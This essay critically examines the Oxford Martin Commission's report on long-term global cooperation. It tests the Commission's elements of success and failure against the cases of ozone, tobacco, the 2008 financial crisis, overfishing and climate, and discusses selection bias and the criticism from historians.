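Patrick complained that the word "sovereignty" does not appear in the Commission's report. The HuffPost essay does acknowledge that every treaty and institution depends on sovereign states being willing to take part, and that they can opt out. The UN80 negotiations suggest how much sovereignty still matters. The resolution calls decisions on mandates the "exclusive prerogative" of member states, and ISHR's *UN80 member states agree on modalities for review of UN mandates* lists China, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan among the supporters that wanted states to have more control over the process.

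Patrick and the Commission meant different things by leadership. The Commission praised individuals such as Nelson Mandela and Gro Harlem Brundtland, the former Norwegian prime minister who helped bring about the tobacco treaty. Patrick was asking which great power would take the kind of leading part that the United States took in building the postwar order in the 1940s. The Commission picked the right countries in hoping that the United States and China would work together, but it gave neither a reason to lead.

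Patrick also called the appeal for shared global values naive, because governments have real disagreements about censoring the internet and intervening to protect civilians. The Commission's own examples support him. It counted the 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests as a success, although the United States and the Soviet Union signed it without sharing an ideology. Common values may make cooperation easier, but a narrow common interest can be enough, so cultural biases are the least convincing of the three factors.

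### Was the failure new, and was it a failure?

Hearson, who reviewed *Divided Nations* for the London School of Economics, thought Goldin exaggerated how much globalisation had changed. Influenza may have killed as many as 50 million people in 1918, long before mass air travel. There were financial crises in the 1930s and 1970s, and migration has come in waves. If such problems are old, the novelty of a "hyper-connected" world cannot be the main reason institutions fail to solve them.

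Hearson also disputed Goldin's praise of the World Health Organization and its networks of experts for preventing pandemics. In 2007 Indonesia, which had suffered more bird flu deaths than any other country, withheld virus samples because it had no guarantee of access to the vaccines that others would make from them. Hearson attributed the escape from recent pandemics to "lucky biology" and expected the response to a serious one to divide along rich and poor lines. Covid-19 proved him right about preparedness and vaccines. When governments adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, 18 years after Indonesia withheld its samples, they still left the rules for exchanging samples and vaccines to a later annex.

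*Gridlock* is less exposed to this criticism because it accepts that earlier cooperation dealt with serious problems and tries to explain why cooperation became harder. It still has to show that cooperation declined, and the political scientist Daniel Drezner doubted that it had in economic governance, where the decline seemed most obvious. In *The System Worked* (2014), he argued that global economic governance performed well after the 2008 financial crisis. World trade and output recovered faster than after 1929, and governments mostly avoided a return to protectionism. He thought observers had blamed global institutions for failures of national policy, especially in the rich countries where most of those observers lived.

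Hale and Held cite the same crisis as evidence of gridlock, because global regulation had failed to stem it. Both judgments can be right if institutions are bad at preventing a crisis but better at containing one. Goldin had allowed for this possibility when he wrote that politicians facing an abyss tend to make brave decisions. Drezner's case still counts against any claim that governance was failing in every area.

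### How the theory changed

Hale and Held came to accept part of this criticism. For *Beyond Gridlock* (2017), they and about a dozen other experts compared 11 fields, from nuclear proliferation to migration, and found that gridlock was widespread but not universal. They identified seven ways around it. Some institutions have enough independence from their members to keep working, and some do technical work that attracts less political conflict. Cities and companies can join states to pursue a common goal, as under the Paris Agreement on climate change. International courts can strengthen campaigners inside a country. A great power may act when a threat comes close, as the United States did during the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Coalitions of reform-minded states and civil society groups can win new treaties, such as the ban on landmines. Finally, individuals or foundations sometimes take the lead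 in response to deadlock.

"Now for the Long Term" praised the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes, whose rulings could adapt old treaties to new situations. But the system's independence depended on powerful members tolerating it. The United States later blocked the appointment of new judges, and in December 2019 the appeals body no longer had enough of them to hear cases.

Hale and Held also added a vicious circle to the theory. Gridlock allows harm such as financial crises to spread, the people affected turn to nationalist leaders, and those leaders reject cooperation, which deepens the gridlock. This is plausible for some countries that the 2008 crisis hit hard. It fits less well with India and China, which Hale and Held also mention, because both economies grew quickly in the years before their article. Hale and Held acknowledged that nationalism has many causes and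 varies from place to place.

In *Long Problems* (2024), Hale extended the study of institutions to long problems such as climate change, whose causes and effects span generations. He identified three difficulties. Early action is most effective, but people have the least reason to act before they feel the effects. Future generations have a great deal at stake but cannot vote or negotiate. Institutions also lag behind, because their rules reflect the conditions in which governments created them, while the problem keeps changing for decades.

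Seen this way, short-termism and gridlock reinforce each other. The unborn are absent from both elections and treaty negotiations, and an agreement that states reach after long delay may suit an earlier stage of the problem. Sunset clauses also pose a difficulty on Hale's account. An institution for a long-term problem has to adapt, which favours regular review, but it also has to outlast governments that want to abolish it. A fixed expiry date helps it adapt but gives those governments a chance to end it. Regular reviews without automatic expiry, which the UN has mostly chosen, avoid that danger but leave inertia largely in place.

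## Past successes and failures of cooperation as evidence

The Commission believed that states could escape gridlock because they had done so before. Its evidence is in Part B of *Now for the Long Term*, which covers past attempts to solve large problems and what helped or hindered them. The Oxford Martin School described the work as a year of research and debate on the successes and failures of recent decades.

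Marien lists eight elements that the Commission thought contributed to success. The examples come from his digest and the executive summary:

- **Crisis:** the 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests, and the Financial Stability Board of 2009.
- **Mutual interests:** the European single market, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.
- **Leadership:** Nelson Mandela in South Africa, and Gro Harlem Brundtland on tobacco.
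- **Inclusion:** the United Nations, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.
- **Networks:** links that let people in different countries cooperate without a central authority.
- **Partnerships:** the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and an alliance that funds vaccines for poor countries.
- **Goals, prizes and indexes:** the Millennium Development Goals, and Transparency International's ranking of corruption.
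- **National transformation:** South Korea's development since the 1960s.

The Commission explained failure with five other elements:

- **Tragedy of the commons:** overfishing, and the shrinking of the Aral Sea to a tenth of its original size by 2007.
- **Lack of intergenerational vision:** the Copenhagen climate summit of 2009 and the Rio+20 summit of 2012.
- **Absence of global oversight:** the 2008 financial crisis.
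- **Vested interests:** tobacco, coal and oil companies.
- **Lack of awareness:** poor public understanding of critical issues, which too much information can make worse.

Some of the examples are weak evidence. One is a network that countries set up to deal with the "Y2K" computer bug, but the Commission also thought the threat had proved overstated. If so, the uneventful start to 2000 does not show that the network worked.

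### The tragedy of the commons

A tragedy of the commons can happen when anyone may use a shared resource. Each person gains by taking more, but together they take more than the resource can replace, and everyone ends up worse off.

Suppose ten boats fish a bay that holds 1,000 tonnes of fish, and the stock grows by 20 per cent a year. If each boat takes 20 tonnes, the catch equals the growth and the stock stays at 1,000. If one boat takes 30 tonnes, it gains 10 tonnes this year. The stock falls to 990, so it grows by 2 tonnes less the next year. All ten boats share that loss, so the boat that overfished loses only 0.2 tonnes a year and seems to have an incentive to overfish again.

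If each of the ten boats takes 30 tonnes a year, the stock falls to 900 tonnes after one year, 780 after two and about 7 after six. By then each boat has caught 180 tonnes and has almost nothing left to catch. At 20 tonnes a year, each boat would have taken nine years to catch the same amount, but could have kept fishing.

In *The Parched Earth of Cooperation* (2016), the legal scholar Bryan Druzin attributes the tragedy of the commons to a lack of trust that others will hold back. But it is not inevitable. Elinor Ostrom won a Nobel prize in economics partly for documenting fishing and farming communities that had made and enforced their own limits.

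### Ozone and the Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. These gases rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and on 16 September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals. (Marien's digest dates it to 1989, the year it took effect.)

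The Commission credited mutual interests for the success of the Montreal Protocol on ozone. Every country also has an interest in a stable climate, so mutual interests alone do not explain why ozone was easier to address. Graff-Zivin and Krumholz (2018), in *Environmental Policy-Making; Theory & Practice*, point out that countries are tempted to leave the work to others on both ozone and carbon. With ozone, a small number of companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes. Governments also made staying out of the protocol costly by restricting trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined. From 1990, rich countries paid into a fund to help poorer ones comply. The Commission conceded that a climate agreement would be much more complex.

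The Montreal Protocol has worked. According to Jehn (2026), 197 countries have adopted it, including every country that ever made large amounts of ozone-depleting chemicals, and production of the main ones has almost ended. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) reports that ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic (*Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, 2025). Those dates come from a 2022 assessment, and the full version of the next one is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

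The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence about this trend. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency for weather and oceans, attributed its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica. The hole averaged 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season, and one scientist estimated that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

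The Montreal Protocol is the Commission's best example, but it also has a gap that shows some institutional inertia. It exempts chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because governments assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that far more escapes. They project a rate of 3.6 per cent for the rest of the century, which could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by 6 to 11 years without new measures, according to IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*.

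### The tobacco treaty

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in May 2003, and it took effect in February 2005. It covers taxes, advertising bans, health warnings and smoke-free places. The Commission credited the leadership of Brundtland, who ran the WHO from 1998 to 2003.

Mamudu, Cairney and Studlar (2015) give the fullest account of how it happened, in *Global Public Policy*. For decades the World Bank and the UN's food agency had treated tobacco as a crop that helped poor countries develop. The UN's contact point for tobacco control was in its trade and development body, where the industry had influence. In the late 1990s responsibility moved to the WHO, which treated tobacco as a health problem and worked with campaigners. The treaty's guidelines later excluded the industry from the process, and none of the 26 non-governmental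 organisations accredited to its governing body had ties to the industry.

Brundtland made much of this happen, but the industry's influence had begun to decline before she arrived, as evidence of harm accumulated and the World Bank changed its position. Mamudu and colleagues think these causes reinforced one another and that trying to separate their effects is a mistake. Attitudes to smoking were also changing, and *Tragedy Revisited* (2018), an article in *Science*, includes this change among shifts in social norms that deliberate political choices cannot explain.

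By October 2014 the treaty had 178 member states plus the European Union, though the United States has never ratified it. Mamudu and colleagues found implementation slow and uneven. Smoking has since continued to fall. The WHO estimated in 2025 that about one adult in five, or 1.2 billion people, still used tobacco, down from one in three in 2000.

The treaty's contribution to this is uncertain. In a 2019 *BMJ* study, Steven Hoffman and colleagues compared cigarette consumption before and after 2003 and found no significant change in the global trend. Consumption fell faster than expected in rich countries but rose in poorer ones. Tobacco is also an easier test of cooperation than ozone or climate, because a government that reduces smoking at home gets most of the benefit itself.

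### The 2008 financial crisis

The Commission cited the financial crisis both as a failure of global oversight and as a spur to new bodies, but those bodies built on earlier ones. The G20's finance ministers had met since 1999, and its national leaders first met in November 2008. The Financial Stability Board replaced the Financial Stability Forum, which was set up in 1999 after the Asian financial crisis.

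An institution created after an earlier crisis provided some oversight before 2008, but it missed the main danger and did not prevent the next crisis. *The Shape of Things to Come*, which looks back at the reform debate of 1998, describes a decision not to rein in the "shadow" financial system, the lightly regulated firms that did much the same work as banks.

Governments responded well to the immediate emergency of the 2008 financial crisis but found longer-term reform harder. According to Haley (2016), in *Think Tank 20*, the G20 countries drew on the lessons of the 1930s and agreed to lend on a massive scale, stimulate their economies and avoid protectionism. In *Five Years After the Fall*, a collection of papers on the crisis, Thomas Bernes concludes that states cooperate most easily on short-term action against immediate threats. An article in the World Economic Forum's *The 2008 crisis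 will be remembered as a watershed moment* (2018) still found serious regulatory shortcomings.

Banks now have to hold more capital than before 2008, but institutions other than banks, including investment funds and insurers, hold about half of the world's financial assets. And when Credit Suisse failed in March 2023, the Swiss government arranged a takeover by its rival UBS instead of using the procedure regulators had designed for such a bank. The 2008 crisis led to more progress in responding to financial crises than in preventing them, which is a problem for a commission concerned with the long term.

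### Overfishing

Overfishing was the Commission's main example of the tragedy of the commons. The year the report came out, WBGU, which advises the German government on global change, wrote in *World in Transition* that people were still massively overfishing the seas despite numerous treaties. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimates that about 10 per cent of stocks were overfished in 1974. Its 2025 review put the share at 35.5 per cent.

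Two agreements have since come into force. One is the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, which members adopted on 17 June 2022 after more than 20 years of talks and which took effect on 15 September 2025. It prohibits subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing already overfished stocks and for fishing in parts of the high seas that no regional body regulates. In the example of the bay, it would stop the government from paying for a boat's fuel once the fish had become scarce, but it would not stop the payments that had put too many boats there. Members left those payments for later negotiations. The agreement is a modest success, but it will lapse if members do not agree on fuller rules within four years of its start, unless they decide otherwise. The Commission wanted sunset clauses of this kind.

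States adopted the High Seas Treaty on 19 June 2023, and it took effect on 17 January 2026. It allows members to create protected areas in the waters beyond national control, which make up about two-thirds of the ocean. Regional fishing bodies still set catch limits. It is too early to see an effect on fish stocks.

### Copenhagen and Paris

Governments went to Copenhagen in December 2009 hoping for a new climate treaty. They left with a short political accord that the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa had negotiated among themselves, and the full conference only "took note" of it. The Commission attributed the disappointing result to a lack of intergenerational vision.

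A dispute about shares explains the failure to cooperate at least as well as short-termism does, as Patrick pointed out in his Council on Foreign Relations review. Governments can argue about shares even when they care a great deal about future generations.

The Copenhagen Accord also looks less like a failure now than it did in 2013. It contained a goal of limiting warming to 2°C, a system of national pledges and a promise of $100 billion a year for poorer countries by 2020. All three carried over into the Paris Agreement, although rich countries met the financial promise two years late. In 2013 the Commission's best case was a global agreement by 2015 that would take effect by 2020. States adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015, and it took effect on 4 November 2016. They reached agreement partly by letting each country choose its own target, which avoided the argument over how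 to divide emissions cuts.

The weakness of that approach is that the targets do not add up to the goal. In late 2025 the UN Environment Programme expected warming of 2.8°C this century under current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries kept all their pledges. Projections at the time of the Paris summit were 3 to 3.5°C. The United States left the agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026. Druzin considered such agreements extremely fragile, but no other country has left, and this one has survived better than he feared.

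### Do the elements separate success from failure?

In these five cases, each of the Commission's two lists fits a mix of successes and failures. If the lists explained outcomes, the first would mostly fit the successes and the second would mostly fit the failures.

| Case | Elements of success | Elements of failure | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Crisis, mutual interests | Shared resource, early industry opposition | Chemicals nearly gone, slow recovery |
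| Tobacco | Leadership, partnerships | Powerful industry opposition | Wide membership, uneven implementation |
| Finance | Crisis, mutual interests, networks | Weak oversight, bank lobbying | Emergency contained, reform incomplete |
| Fisheries | Mutual interests | Shared resource, subsidised fleets | Two new treaties, a third of stocks overfished |
| Climate | Inclusion, mutual interests, the IPCC | Shared resource, fossil fuel interests | Lower projected warming, goal out of reach on current policies |

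Vested interests fought the tobacco treaty and lost, so their presence alone predicts little about whether cooperation will succeed. Whether they have a place in the negotiations may matter more. Oil-producing states have had one throughout the climate talks, where decisions require consensus.

Inclusion doesn't reliably lead to success either. Almost every country was at Copenhagen, while only a few people negotiated the ozone agreement. In *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, published by the Geneva science diplomacy foundation GESDA, an expert recalls that the UN Environment Programme fought to keep the General Assembly out because "it's easier to get 20 people to agree than 200". Broad membership came later, once there was an agreement worth joining.

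The cost of acting, which is on neither list, fits these cases better. Substitutes for CFCs were affordable, and governments can raise money by taxing cigarettes. Replacing fossil fuels or scrapping fishing fleets is much more expensive for the countries that depend on them. Five cases are too few to prove that cost is decisive, but the Commission should have included it in its analysis.

### Why cases chosen by outcome cannot show causes

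Suppose there have been 100 attempts at cooperation. Eighty followed a crisis, 20 did not, and a quarter of each group succeeded. Of the 25 successes, 20 followed a crisis. Anyone who studied only the successes would conclude that crises help, although attempts without a crisis succeeded at the same rate.

The Commission studied failures as well as successes, which is better than studying successes alone. But its list of explanations for success has nothing in common with its list for failure, so readers cannot tell from them how often strong leadership came before a failure, or how often agreements passed despite vested interests. With eight explanations for success and only a handful of cases, it is also easy to find an explanation that fits each case after the fact.

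To make a matched comparison, researchers would first define success, perhaps as a measured fall in the harm within 20 years. Treating a signature as success would make it hard to judge Copenhagen's accord and the tobacco treaty. They would then collect attempts at cooperation regardless of outcome, and include problems on which talks never began. Finally, they would pair attempts that were alike in cost, number of countries and available technology but differed in one element, such as leadership.

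Ozone and carbon make a poor comparison because they differ in all three respects. Regional fisheries make a closer one. In the FAO's 2025 review, 92.7 per cent of stocks in the north-east Pacific were at sustainable levels, compared with 35.1 per cent in the Mediterranean and Black Sea. The resource is similar, but the United States and Canada are mainly responsible for the first region, while more than 20 countries share the second. But the North Americans also have more money for monitoring, so the number of countries may not be the cause of the difference.

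Within a country, researchers can sometimes solve this problem with an experiment. Graff-Zivin and Krumholz describe one in Uganda that randomly chose who in 60 villages would be offered $28 a year for each hectare of forest they preserved. Deforestation fell by half in the villages that received the programme. Nobody can assign treaties or leaders at random, so evidence about global cooperation will always be weaker. WRI's *Ramping Up Governance of the Global Environmental Commons* finds a mixed record even within environmental policy and notes that theorists disagree about how likely cooperation is.

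Even so, the Montreal Protocol is enough to refute the idea that states can never cooperate on a long-term problem.

### The missing historians

In *The bonfire of the humanities*, the introduction to their book *The History Manifesto* (2014), the historians Jo Guldi and David Armitage called *Now for the Long Term* the most ambitious diagnosis of short-termism to date, but complained that the Commission had no historians. The report's section "Looking Back to Look Forward" used few examples from before the late 1940s, and most of its evidence came from the previous 30 years. They considered this "historical myopia" a symptom of the short-termism that the Commission wanted to cure.

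Lamy had already explained the choice at the launch, when he told The Conversation that the Commission had looked at what had and had not worked over the last 30 years instead of starting from abstract ideas. He called this a "scientific, not a philosophical approach". Recent cases involve nearly 200 states, modern companies and the present international institutions, so their lessons should apply more directly than those of an agreement between empires.

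But 30 years is a short time for judging long-term policies. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol 26 years before the Commission reported, and the Antarctic ozone layer may not recover until 2066. Older history can also be useful, as it was when the G20 drew on the experience of the 1930s.

The Commission could have learned, for example, from the fur seal treaty of 1911. Hunters were killing seals at sea in the North Pacific faster than the herds could breed. The United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, acting for Canada, agreed to end hunting at sea. The United States and Russia, which controlled the main breeding islands, gave Japan and Canada a share of the skins they took on land, and the herds recovered. The treaty settled who would pay, the question Patrick thought the Commission had neglected.

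Guldi and Armitage's criticism is strongest against the Oxford Martin Commission for Future Generations' claim about the "increasing short-termism of modern politics". Nobody can establish an increase without knowing how far ahead earlier politicians looked, and Guldi and Armitage do not supply that baseline either. They show that use of the word "short-termism" rose steeply after the 1980s, but people may have begun to complain more about an old habit.

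The criticism weakens the claim that today's institutions handle long-term problems badly much less, because that claim depends on how they perform now. Historians would not have removed the problem of selection either. If they had chosen the fur seal treaty because it succeeded, it would have been no better than the Montreal Protocol as evidence of what makes cooperation succeed.
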